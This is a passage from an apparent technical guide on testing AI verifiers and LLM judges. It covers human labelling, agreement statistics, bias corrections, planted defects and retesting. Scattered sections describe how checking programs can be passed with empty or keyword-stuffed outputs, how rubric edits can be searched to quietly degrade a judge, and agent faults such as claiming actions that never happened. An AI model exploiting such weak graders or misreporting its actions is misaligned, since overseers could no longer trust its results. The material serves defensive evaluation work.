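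The guide has rules for many cases that labelers might otherwise dispute. Rechecking finished work generally doesn't count as progress, and only the step that first achieves a subgoal counts as completing it. If a required file is missing, the subgoal counts as infeasible, even if the agent creates a different file to use instead.

At first, a reviewer commented on each annotator's labels. These comments were accurate but incomplete, because a single task could take 5 to 20 hours to label. Wang and colleagues therefore had each reviewer label the whole task before seeing the annotator's work. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the task went back for rework. The project took more than 5,000 hours of work.

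Ideally, the labellers should also have had no part in building the verifier. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes KNOWS, a benchmark in which agents research a topic on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert who hadn't written the benchmark's checking programs judged 100 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 82% (kappa 0.64). On another 100 decisions, all made by language models, agreement was 89% (kappa 0.69).

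### Keeping whole tasks together

Steps from one task share a question and often succeed or fail together. If step 2 of the ducks problem fails, steps 3 and 4 usually fail too. A verifier trained on steps 2 and 3 and tested on step 4 might recognise step 4 as part of a failed task without judging the step itself. Its test score would then be higher than its accuracy on new tasks.

All the steps of a task therefore belong on the same side of the split, along with any other attempts at that task. Near-copies of a task should also stay together. Gill and colleagues wrote some of their tasks by changing the subject of an existing one. For example, a request for slides on the history of video games became a request for slides on gene editing. If a verifier is trained on one of these tasks, the other will closely resemble its training data.

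Sung and colleagues probably split VeriLA's classifier data by step rather than by whole task. They set aside some tasks to test their task-level scores, then divided the rest into training and test sets for the classifier. They don't say whether they kept each task's steps together in that second split, but in all four datasets the test set is 20% of the steps, rounded up (195 of 973, 82 of 409, 53 of 264 and 145 of 723). A split by whole tasks would be unlikely to produce that result four times.

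With a random 80/20 split, a test step from a task with three labelled steps has a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. This may have little effect on VeriLA's accuracy, because the input to its random forest is 26 numbers per step and doesn't include the question's text. A model that takes the agent's record directly as input could memorize much more. Retraining with whole tasks held out would show how far accuracy falls.

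### Half of VeriLA's labels

For the GSM8K word problems, Sung and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at an average of $14 an hour. The workers had to pass a qualification test. Three of them labelled each of the 1,975 steps as successful or not, given the agent's role, input and criteria. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.41. Because agreement was low, the researchers kept only the 973 steps, or 49%, on which all three workers agreed.

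These figures are not quite consistent. When three people each give a yes-or-no label, all three pairs of people agree on a unanimous step, and one of the three pairs agrees on a split step. Average agreement is therefore 0.493 + 0.507 / 3 = 0.66. Chance agreement is at least 0.50 with two possible labels, so kappa can't exceed (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32. Perhaps the workers had a third option, such as "unsure", or the researchers dropped some unanimous steps for another reason.

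Removing the disputed steps gives cleaner training labels, but it probably also removes many of the hard cases. The "9 apples" answer has the right number in a debatable format, so one worker might accept it and another reject it. Workers could also disagree about a step that subtracts correctly from a wrong number. Careless workers will have caused some of the disputes, and losing those steps does less harm.

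The researchers also never tested the classifier on a disputed step, since the 778 training steps and 195 test steps for GSM8K add up to exactly 973. If the classifier were right on 88% of the unanimous steps (VeriLA's average across all four datasets) and 60% of the disputed ones (an invented figure), its accuracy on all the steps would be 74%. The total also suggests that the 53 GSM8K tasks missing from the list of training tasks had no unanimous steps, and so weren't a held-out test set.

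Keeping only the steps on which all workers agree can also make failures rarer in the data. Suppose each of three workers recognises 90% of correct steps but only 70% of failed ones, and their errors are independent. All three then give the right label to 0.9³ × 80 ≈ 58 of 80 correct steps and 0.7³ × 20 ≈ 7 of 20 failed ones, so the filter keeps nearly three-quarters of the correct steps but only about a third of the failures.

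It would be better to send the disputed steps to a third person with more experience, then report the verifier's accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed steps. If the third person can't decide either, the criterion or the guide probably needs rewriting.

For the other three datasets, VeriLA uses step labels made by its three authors. They probably took more care than the crowd workers, but they had also designed the system they were testing. VeriLA reports no agreement figure for these labels.

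### When people and the judge use the same criteria

Sung and colleagues gave their annotators the same criteria that the judge used. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes the test partly circular. Agreement between the labels and the judge shows that people and the model apply the criteria in the same way, but not that the criteria capture correctness. This is an inference from the study's design, as the study didn't test for the problem.

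Suppose the plan for the ducks problem tells step 3 to add the baking eggs instead of subtracting them. The step receives 13 and 4 and returns 17. The sum is correct, the format is right and the step had both numbers. The judge passes the step, and so does an annotator who follows the criteria, although Janet doesn't have 17 eggs to sell. Sung and colleagues removed faulty plans by hand, so this case shouldn't appear in their data, but a company running agents would not have that manual check.

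To measure the problem, a second group could label some of the steps without seeing the criteria, answering a plain question such as "Could the next step safely use this result?" Their labels would be noisier, because people have different ideas of a good result, but failures that only this group noticed would point to missing criteria.

An independently known result is even better. A program can recompute each subtraction from the original question. Sung and colleagues also had one for whole tasks, since they counted a task as solved if its final answer matched the dataset's. That label doesn't depend on their criteria, but they used it only to test task-level scores, on at most 40 tasks per dataset.

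### Labelling single steps in long runs

In *OSWorld-Pro*, the human labelers had a detailed guide, but the judge's published prompt contains few of its definitions. The judge has to decide whether each subgoal is feasible, progressing or completed, and the prompt doesn't define those terms. The table shows how well two people agreed with each other, alongside the results of the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one.

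| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | Macro-F1, person | Macro-F1, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was good at recognising the target and the moment of completion but poor at judging feasibility. In this benchmark, a subgoal is infeasible if, for example, a required file is missing or an earlier condition hasn't been met. Feasibility is therefore close to context sufficiency, the criterion that helps a step verifier trace an error to its source.

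Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective, because an option may look unavailable until someone finds the right menu. People agreed less on these questions, but their kappa of 0.847 is still high, so subjectivity can't explain most of the gap. The missing definitions may explain some of it. The judge was also too optimistic. People marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible, while the judge marked 9.7% with reasoning turned off and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

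These errors mattered less for the final result. The judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a person. A team could therefore use it to score agents, but shouldn't rely on it to find steps where something outside the agent's control blocked the work.

### Labels before and after seeing the verdict

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier, which judges web agents from selected screenshots, on two sets of runs by the same agent. Their own experts labelled 140 runs. Annotators at Browserbase, an outside company, labelled another 106 after practising on 10 runs with known labels. Two people labelled each of these 106 runs, and a third broke ties. The results are averages from running the verifier three times.

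| | 140 internal runs | 106 external runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for outcome | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| False passes | 1% | 8% |
| False alarms | 32% | 31% |
| Kappa for process | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The verifier rarely accepts a failed run but rejects almost a third of successful ones. The outside annotators had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 with each other when judging outcomes. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

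That conclusion depends on when people gave their labels. The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and the scored rubric and said whether they agreed. The kappa of 0.58 uses the second-stage labels. In a separate comparison of the two stages, kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The published rates fit the following counts.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
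|---|---|---|
| Runs that people called successes | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, rejected by the verifier | 18 (62%) | 6 (35%) |
| Runs that people called failures | 77 | 89 |
| Of these, accepted by the verifier | 4 (5%) | 4 (4%) |
| Kappa with the verifier | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier accepted the same number of runs in both columns, and agreement improved because people changed their labels. Individual annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 33 of them to match the verifier. In 31 of the 34, they changed a success to a failure after the verifier had reported a failure.

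Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and an annotator trusted the result, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car still visible in the list. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The annotator wrote that the reviews had made them more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

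Other changes may come from anchoring, the tendency to move towards an answer one has already seen. A tired annotator who reads a confident explanation can come to believe that a trivial fault is serious. The study can't separate the two effects, because every annotator saw the verifier's real verdict. A team could separate them by showing some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with a plausible explanation and counting how often they accept it. It could also give the disputed runs to an expert who hasn't seen them, along with the arguments for both sides, without saying which came from the verifier.

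Until someone does this, the verifier's two kappas are best read as a range. Before seeing the verdict, the annotators agreed with each other (0.57) much better than the verifier agreed with their combined label (0.39). After they saw it, the verifier agreed with their combined label (0.63) better than they agreed with each other (0.53). The first comparison probably underrates the verifier, because the annotators had missed some real failures, and the second probably overrates it.

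The later labels also give the Universal Verifier an advantage over its rivals, because people revised them after reading its reasoning. The older verifiers WebJudge and WebVoyager had kappas of 0.26 and 0.13 against these revised labels on the external runs.

The early labels aren't fully independent of the verifier either. In the first stage, annotators could see the criteria the verifier had generated, though not its scores, so they were partly judging by its definition of success.

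### Tuning a verifier against its labels

Rosset and colleagues used the internal runs both to develop and to test the verifier. Over three weeks, one of them ran 32 experiments, each time changing the system and measuring its agreement with the human labels. Outcome kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. The finished system has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

They then gave the same job to an automated research agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It had to raise kappa without increasing the false pass rate, and the system undid any change that broke this rule. When the agent started with the code but no prompts, it levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 after roughly a day. When it started from the researcher's best version, it improved on that version.

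After seeing the verifier fail many runs over minor faults, the researcher added a general rule to separate these from critical ones. The agent mostly adjusted the wording to fix individual cases. Its most effective change was to show the rubric score to the part of the system that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, that part had to name a specific critical fault before it could fail the run.

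Repeated tuning on the same 140 runs can produce a verifier that works better on those runs than on new ones. Each experiment the researchers keep because kappa went up adds to this risk. A second agent checked that the prompts didn't contain memorised test examples, but a general-sounding rule can still fit a few cases by accident.

Random variation makes this worse. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. The automated agent kept its sixth version after a good score, then rejected its eighth because it scored lower. When the agent reran the sixth version unchanged, kappa was only 0.64, so the earlier score had been lucky. The agent then tried the rejected changes again and kept them. If scores vary by about 0.03 from run to run, the best of 32 equally good versions will look about 0.06 better than it is.

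The internal kappa of 0.64 is therefore a development score. The external runs were not used for tuning, but people settled their final labels after seeing the verifier's verdicts. Only the kappa of 0.39 avoids both problems, but it relies on annotators who missed some failures. A cleaner design would use one set of tasks for tuning and another for a single final test, with expert labels that nobody changes after seeing the verifier's output.

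### Margins of error

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty when there are few of them. The verifier in the 100-step table caught 12 of 20 failures, a recall of 60%. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval, where *z* is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.60 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the verifier may miss most failures or catch more than three-quarters of them. Its false alarm rate is more certain because it was measured on 80 correct steps, where three false alarms give an interval of 1% to 10%.

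The number of failures therefore determines how much labelling a team needs. Narrowing the recall interval to about ten percentage points either side takes roughly 92 failed steps. If 20% of steps fail, the team has to label about 460 steps to find that many.

The published results have similar margins of error. The external test of the Universal Verifier had only 17 successes under the revised labels, and the verifier rejected six of them, so the interval for its false alarm rate runs from 17% to 59%. The internal runs appear to include 59 failures. Even if the verifier had accepted none of them, its actual false pass rate could be as high as 6%.

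The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but 20 failed steps might come from only eight tasks. To allow for this, a program can draw whole tasks at random, with replacement, until it has as many tasks as the original sample, and then recalculate recall. It repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval will usually be wider than the Wilson interval.

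### Correcting the pass rate

The verifier in the table passed 85% of the steps, although only 80% were correct. If its error rates are known, a team can work backwards to the true figure. Let *θ* be the true share of correct steps, *q₁* the share of correct steps that the verifier passes, and *q₀* the share of failed steps that it flags. The observed pass rate *p* is then:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

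Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the table, *q₁* is 77/80 = 0.9625 and *q₀* is 0.60, so *θ* = (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.9625 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.5625 = 80%. This necessarily matches the human pass rate, because the error rates come from the same 100 steps. The correction is more useful for a new batch that nobody has labelled. If the verifier passes 78% of the new steps, the estimate is 0.38 / 0.5625 = 68%.

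Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for errors in *q₀* and *q₁* as well as in *p*. Suppose the verifier judges 1,000 new steps and again passes 85%. With error rates from the 100 labelled steps, the interval for the share of correct steps is about 69% to 91%. Counting the correct steps in the labelled sample gives a narrower interval, 71% to 87%. The team should use this human count if the labelled steps are a random sample of the batch in question. The correction is for batches where the failure rate may have changed.

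More labels make the interval narrower, but how much narrower depends on whether the labelled examples are correct or failed. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then using the first estimates to decide how many more of each to label. In one of their examples, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and it took about 200 labels, half of them for correct answers and half for wrong ones, to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

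### When the correction fails

The denominator, *q₀* + *q₁* − 1, is the rescaled balanced accuracy, also called Youden's J. The formula is undefined if J is zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists a non-zero J among its conditions, along with separate samples for measuring the error rates and the pass rate. A small J magnifies errors in the observed pass rate. If J is 0.1, a two-point error becomes a 20-point error in the estimate.

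The correction also assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for the new steps as for the labelled ones. It remains valid if only the agent's failure rate changes, but new kinds of failure can change the verifier's error rates. Suppose a new version of the agent is still right 80% of the time, but its mistakes look more convincing and the verifier catches only 40% of them. The observed pass rate rises to 0.80 × 0.9625 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 89%. Using the old error rates, the correction gives 0.49 / 0.5625 = 87%, so the agent appears to have improved by seven points even though its true accuracy is still 80%.

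In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found large differences of this kind in real data. Two judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives J for each combination of judge and model.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
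| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In Fiedler's simulations, the correction sometimes moved the comparison further from the truth.

If a team measures a verifier's error rates only on steps where all its annotators agreed, as VeriLA's filter would require, the verifier will look more accurate than it is on ordinary steps. Any correction based on those rates will then be too small.

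An alternative called PPI++ starts with the share of labelled steps that people marked correct, then adds some fraction of the change in the verifier's pass rate from the labelled steps to the new ones. If people found 80% correct and the verifier's pass rate rose from 85% to 86%, the estimate would be at most 81%. This method performed well in Fiedler's simulations, even with a weak judge, but it needs labelled steps from every agent being compared. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type can be biased when the new steps differ from the labelled ones.

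Whichever method a team uses, it needs labels for some of each agent's outputs to find out whether the verifier's error rates differ between agents. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each agent and the difference in J between agents, with intervals. Using the same error rates for different agents requires an interval for the difference that includes zero, but that isn't sufficient, because a small sample can easily hide a real difference.

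## Testing whether the verifier detects correctness or surface features

A verifier can agree with careful human labels without detecting correctness. It may be responding to surface features such as length, layout and wording, which often accompany correctness but don't make an output correct. Neat, complete-looking work is usually right, so a verifier that responds only to neatness still gives the right verdict on most ordinary outputs.

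Suppose an agent answers the ducks problem and 99 others like it, and each answer should be only a number. The answers might turn out like this (the counts are invented).

| | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | 78 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 4 | 16 |

A program that checked only the format would classify 78 + 16 = 94 of the numbers correctly. It would accept the four wrong numbers in the right format, and a busy person is likely to miss those too. With 25 answers in each cell, the same program would classify only half of them correctly.

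*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges comparing answers about images favoured the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. In the original data, the wrong answer was the more informative one in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A fall from 65% to 52%, for example, would mean that the judges were right on about 88% of pairs where the correct answer was more informative, and on about 16% of pairs where the wrong answer was.

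Three different faults can produce a verifier like this:

- The criteria omit something that matters. If a multiplication step has criteria only for format and context, nothing checks the product.
- The judge misapplies a criterion. It answers yes to "Is the result correct?" because the working looks thorough.
- The classifier relies on a correlated cue. The judge marks the result as wrong, but the classifier passes the step because steps of that type usually succeed.

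A person can find the source of the error by literally applying the written criteria to wrong outputs that the verifier passed. If the person has to pass an output too, the criteria need work. If the person fails it on a criterion that the judge marked as met, the judge is wrong. If the person fails it but agrees with the judge on every criterion, the problem is in the classifier or rule that combines the judge's answers.

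### Six tests

The first three tests use outputs that the team has already collected, so it makes sense to start with them.

| Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare verdicts with an outcome that doesn't depend on the criteria | Agreement is much lower than with labels based on the criteria |
| 2. Compare the verifier with a baseline that uses only length, format and step type | The verifier isn't clearly better |
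| 3. Remove one criterion at a time | Removing an essential criterion changes nothing, or removing any criterion raises accuracy |
| 4. Change the content but not the form, then the form but not the content | The verdict stays the same in the first case or changes in the second |
| 5. Plant known defects in correct outputs | The verifier flags the faulty copies hardly more often than the originals |
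| 6. Use agents and tasks that played no part in development | False passes or false alarms clearly increase |

### Independent outcomes and simple baselines

The ducks problem has a known answer, $18, that doesn't depend on the judge's criteria. Checking the judge against that answer avoids the circularity of checking it against labels from people who used the same criteria. Criteria that look sensible can fail when compared with real outcomes, as most of the OpenHands critic's features did.

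The second test adds length and format to the step-type baseline for VeriLA's classifier. Length alone can be a strong predictor of failure. Rosset and colleagues examined 707 runs that had exceeded their step budget, all from a public collection of web-agent trajectories. Human annotators had labelled 94% of these runs as failures. A rule that marked every such run as a failure would be 94% accurate on them, but it would reject all of the roughly 42 successes.

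A verifier that beats the baseline may still rely partly on length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that scores 85% on the first group and 60% on the second has a length bias of 25 points. For a verifier that judges one output at a time, the team can compare how often it wrongly passes long failed outputs and short ones. A higher rate on long outputs suggests a length bias, although mistakes in them may also be harder to find.

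### Removing criteria

VeriLA's ablation removed all the criterion scores together, so it doesn't show which criteria mattered. A team can find out by removing one criterion at a time and retraining any classifier after each removal. If the verifier is just as accurate on subtraction steps without the "correct result" criterion, its verdicts on those steps depend on something else.

Overlapping criteria can hide the effect of removing one of them. If a rubric includes both "Is the result correct?" and "Does the output equal the first number minus the second?", removing either one may change nothing because the other remains. The team should remove such criteria together.

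Removing a criterion can also raise accuracy, which means the criterion was misleading the judge. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measured how much a bad rubric can lower a judge's accuracy. It used pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more attractive style. Two small models wrote several rubrics for each pair, GPT-5 rated the rubrics, and judges trained from the same models then chose between the two responses. The table shows accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric.

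| | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random rubric | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Low-quality rubric | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| High-quality rubric | 58.5% | 74.7% |

GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the better response from the worse one, so some of the difference comes from the rating method. Even so, the judges followed bad rubrics on pairs where they would have done better with no rubric.

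Kawabata and Sugawara measure a rubric's effect with a margin:

margin = log(probability of the correct verdict) − log(probability of the wrong verdict)

C2 trains a verifier to recognise misleading rubrics and judge without them. It first labels rubrics by their effect on a judge's margin, which is the log of the probability of the correct verdict divided by the probability of the wrong one. A rubric is labelled misleading if the margin with it is below both zero and the margin without a rubric, and helpful if that margin is above both. For example, a rubric that lowers the probability of the correct verdict from 0.6 to 0.4 is misleading, because the margin falls from log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to −0.41. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 58.3% for Tulu3 and 78.5% for Qwen3, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for similar verifiers that never used rubrics.

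Ignoring an expert-written criterion would be riskier, because the criterion may be right even if the judge applies it badly. But a team can calculate each criterion's margin on labelled examples to find which criteria most need attention.

### Changing form and content separately

The fourth test needs outputs with all four combinations of right or wrong number and right or wrong format. For the last step of the ducks problem, they could be as follows.

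| | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | 18 | Janet earns eighteen dollars a day |
| Wrong number | 16 | Janet earns sixteen dollars a day |

The "correct result" criterion should pass both outputs in the top row and fail both in the bottom row. The "correct format" criterion should pass the left column and fail the right one. If the step requires both, only "18" should pass overall.

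Suppose a team makes these four outputs for each of 50 problems and asks a judge whether each result is correct. The judge answers yes at the following rates, which are invented for illustration.

| | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | 96% | 60% |
| Wrong number | 40% | 6% |

Changing the number while keeping the format changes the pass rate by an average of (56 + 54) / 2 = 55 points. Changing the format while keeping the number changes the pass rate by an average of (36 + 34) / 2 = 35 points, though it should barely affect it. This judge would be right about 94% of the time on the 100 ordinary answers at the start of this section, but its accuracy on the balanced set is 77.5%.

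*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that generates such tests automatically. The software inverts the meaning of an output to check that the verdict flips, and separately changes the formatting, wording or length to check that the verdict stays the same.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. Soumik calculated a similar score for answers padded to almost three times their original length.

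| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. But on 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown an average of 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The preference for length didn't depend on word count alone. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

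Newer judges have different biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models released in 2026 and two from 2024. It measured the effect of an irrelevant cue as the share of verdicts that changed when the cue was added, minus the share that changed when the same prompt was sent twice. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts with the cue and 4% when the prompt is repeated, the cue accounts for 8 percentage points.

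Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. Padding still affected verdicts, but in the opposite direction, with all five 2026 models marking down a good answer when the researchers padded it. An emotional tone and invented citations also still influenced verdicts.

A judge may favor or penalize a cue, so the team has to add it to both good and bad outputs. Lukassen and colleagues tested a group of classifier-like judges similar to Jev. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the typical judge's accuracy from 66% to 81%, which alone would look like an improvement. Adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%, because the judges tended to reject whichever answer had the citation. Rejecting an implausible citation may be reasonable, and the emotional rewrites may also have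 made answers less clear, so these tests don't isolate bias perfectly.

Both studies asked judges to compare two answers. A team whose verifier judges single steps should measure how often each change of form alters a pass or fail verdict.

### Planting known defects

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested its checking programs for agents that do office work. Coding models had written 603 programs, and all of them gave the reference answers full marks. The team then corrupted the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks.

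None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, an individual check caught the error, but the weighted average fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. A gate on the key number would fix those 13 programs, but the other 25 need a check that detects the error.

Shi and colleagues also describe graders that agents can satisfy with very little work. Some search only for certain numbers or keywords, so an unstructured block of text can score 1.0 without a table or any labels. Others give more than 80% to a blank template or an unedited copy of the original file. These suggest some cheap tests that every verifier should fail:

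- an empty output or blank template
- the original file with no changes
- the task's instructions copied into the answer
- the right numbers with no labels, or with the wrong ones

For the ducks problem, "16, 3, 4, 2, 13, 9, 18" contains the correct answer but doesn't identify it, so it should fail.

Planted defects can also show that a judge is missing evidence. One of Scale's judges gave a known-perfect financial memo only 0.5. Text extraction had dropped the memo's charts, but the judge still marked the criteria about them as met. After the team added a model that could see the charts, the memo scored 0.98. Testing the judge on a memo with a deliberately wrong chart would have revealed the problem directly.

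#### Comparing each defect with its original

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It can't have detected those faults, because the faulty and correct versions looked identical to it. The measure to report is therefore the difference:

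paired discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

The judge flagged 84% of the runs with a fault that broke the final result. But its paired discrimination was only 0.39, so it must also have flagged about 45% of the matching correct runs.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the same method to agents that work with medical records. It tested six judges on 193 correct runs and 416 copies of them, each with one fault added. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. When they saw the full trajectory, paired discrimination reached 0.75. Most of the improvement came from seeing the agent's actions and the data that the records system returned. Seeing the agent's written reasoning didn't help overall, and it made judges worse at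 spotting misreported values.

The table compares the judges with a rule-based program on some of the faults.

| Planted fault | Caught by the program | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Claimed an action that never happened | 100% | 90% |
| Reported a value that contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
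| All eight kinds of fault | 71% | 87% |

Together, the program and the majority vote caught 97% of the planted faults. They may do worse in practice. All the correct runs Ghafouri selected were ones the program had already passed, so the program could not raise a false alarm. Faults are also far more common in this kind of test than in normal use. If only 1% of runs were faulty, about 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real.

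#### When a judge finds the defect but passes the work

Sometimes the judge detects a fault without acting on it. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the record. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that in 22 of 23 cases, a judge of research materials correctly called a planted defect critical but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. It is safer to have the judge list the faults and a program calculate the verdict from them.

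A small drop in the total score can also come from the rubric's weights. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) planted seven errors, each in a separate copy of one project, and had seven models grade each copy against 26 criteria. The original averaged 95%, and a copy with the wrong main result in its headline averaged 92%. The graders may have missed that error, or the rubric may have given it few points. Only one error lowered the average sharply, to 14%. That copy used made-up data presented as downloaded, for which the rubric gives zero. One grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, still gave it 100%. A team can tell a missed error from a small penalty by checking the score on the relevant criterion.

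#### How hard to make the defects

Easy defects can make a verifier look better than it is. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) reports that a verifier's success at rejecting sequences with a visibly wrong start is weak evidence that it will reject sequences where only the middle is wrong. In the ducks problem, swapping the numbers of eggs used for breakfast and baking in step 1 makes a good hard defect, because the final answer is still $18.

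Planted defects also cover only mistakes that somebody anticipated, so *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents, adds 450 trajectories that people labelled. A judge that received the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt agreed with 72% of the labels, and 47% of the trajectories it accepted were failures. The platform's own verifier agreed with 98% of the labels.

### New agents, new tasks and edited criteria

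To test whether a verifier has learned patterns specific to particular agents or tasks, a team can leave out one agent, or one kind of task, during development and use it only for testing. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a small verifier that picks the best of several attempts at a task and was trained mostly on data from work in a computer terminal. On a terminal benchmark, agents succeeded 90.2% of the time when Scout chose the attempt, compared with 84.3% when the best other model chose. On software repairs, Scout's lead was much smaller, at 78.0% to 77.4%.

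A verifier trained on one model's outputs can sometimes work well on another's. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) trained a verifier on one driving model's plans and used it to choose among the plans of two others. Its choices had average errors of 1.75 and 1.52 metres, almost the same as the 1.72 and 1.52 metres for verifiers trained on those models' own plans.

Testing on new tasks also matters when only the wording of the criteria changes. *When Rubrics Backfire*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that reasonable-looking edits to a rubric preserved a judge's benchmark scores while cutting its accuracy on other data by up to 27.9%. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) give the full design in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. They paired a benchmark, used to approve edits, with a target dataset representing the judge's real work. An automated search looked for edits that kept the judge's agreement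 with people on the benchmark but reduced it on the target.

In the worst case, which concerned harmlessness, benchmark accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% while target accuracy fell from 82.6% to 54.7%. In blind comparisons, people tended to favour the edited rubrics over the originals. Requiring the edits to pass a second benchmark did not reduce the 27.9-point loss.

Ordinary editing is less dangerous than this because nobody is searching for harmful changes. For questions of helpfulness, even the deliberate search lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points. When Ding and colleagues tuned rubrics only to improve the benchmark score, the same judge's target accuracy changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. Still, a 4.7-point loss matters, and the benchmark did not reveal it.

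### When to retest

A verdict depends on the criteria, the prompt, the judge model and how the verifier combines the answers, so changing any of them creates a new verifier with unknown error rates. A practical rule is to run the old and new versions on the same labelled outputs from every kind of task, read every verdict that changed, and reject the new version if it misses a critical planted defect or does clearly worse on any kind of task.

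| Change | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Wording of a criterion | Relabel affected outputs if the meaning changed, and repeat the test of form and content |
| Prompt or evidence | Repeat the planted defects, including those that depend on the new evidence |
| Judge model | Repeat all the style and length tests, and retrain any classifier that uses the judge's scores |
| The agent | Label some of its new outputs |

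A new judge model needs the full set because its biases may be the opposite of the old judge's, as they were for padding. A classifier that learned to discount the old judge's unreliable context scores may also wrongly discount the new judge's.

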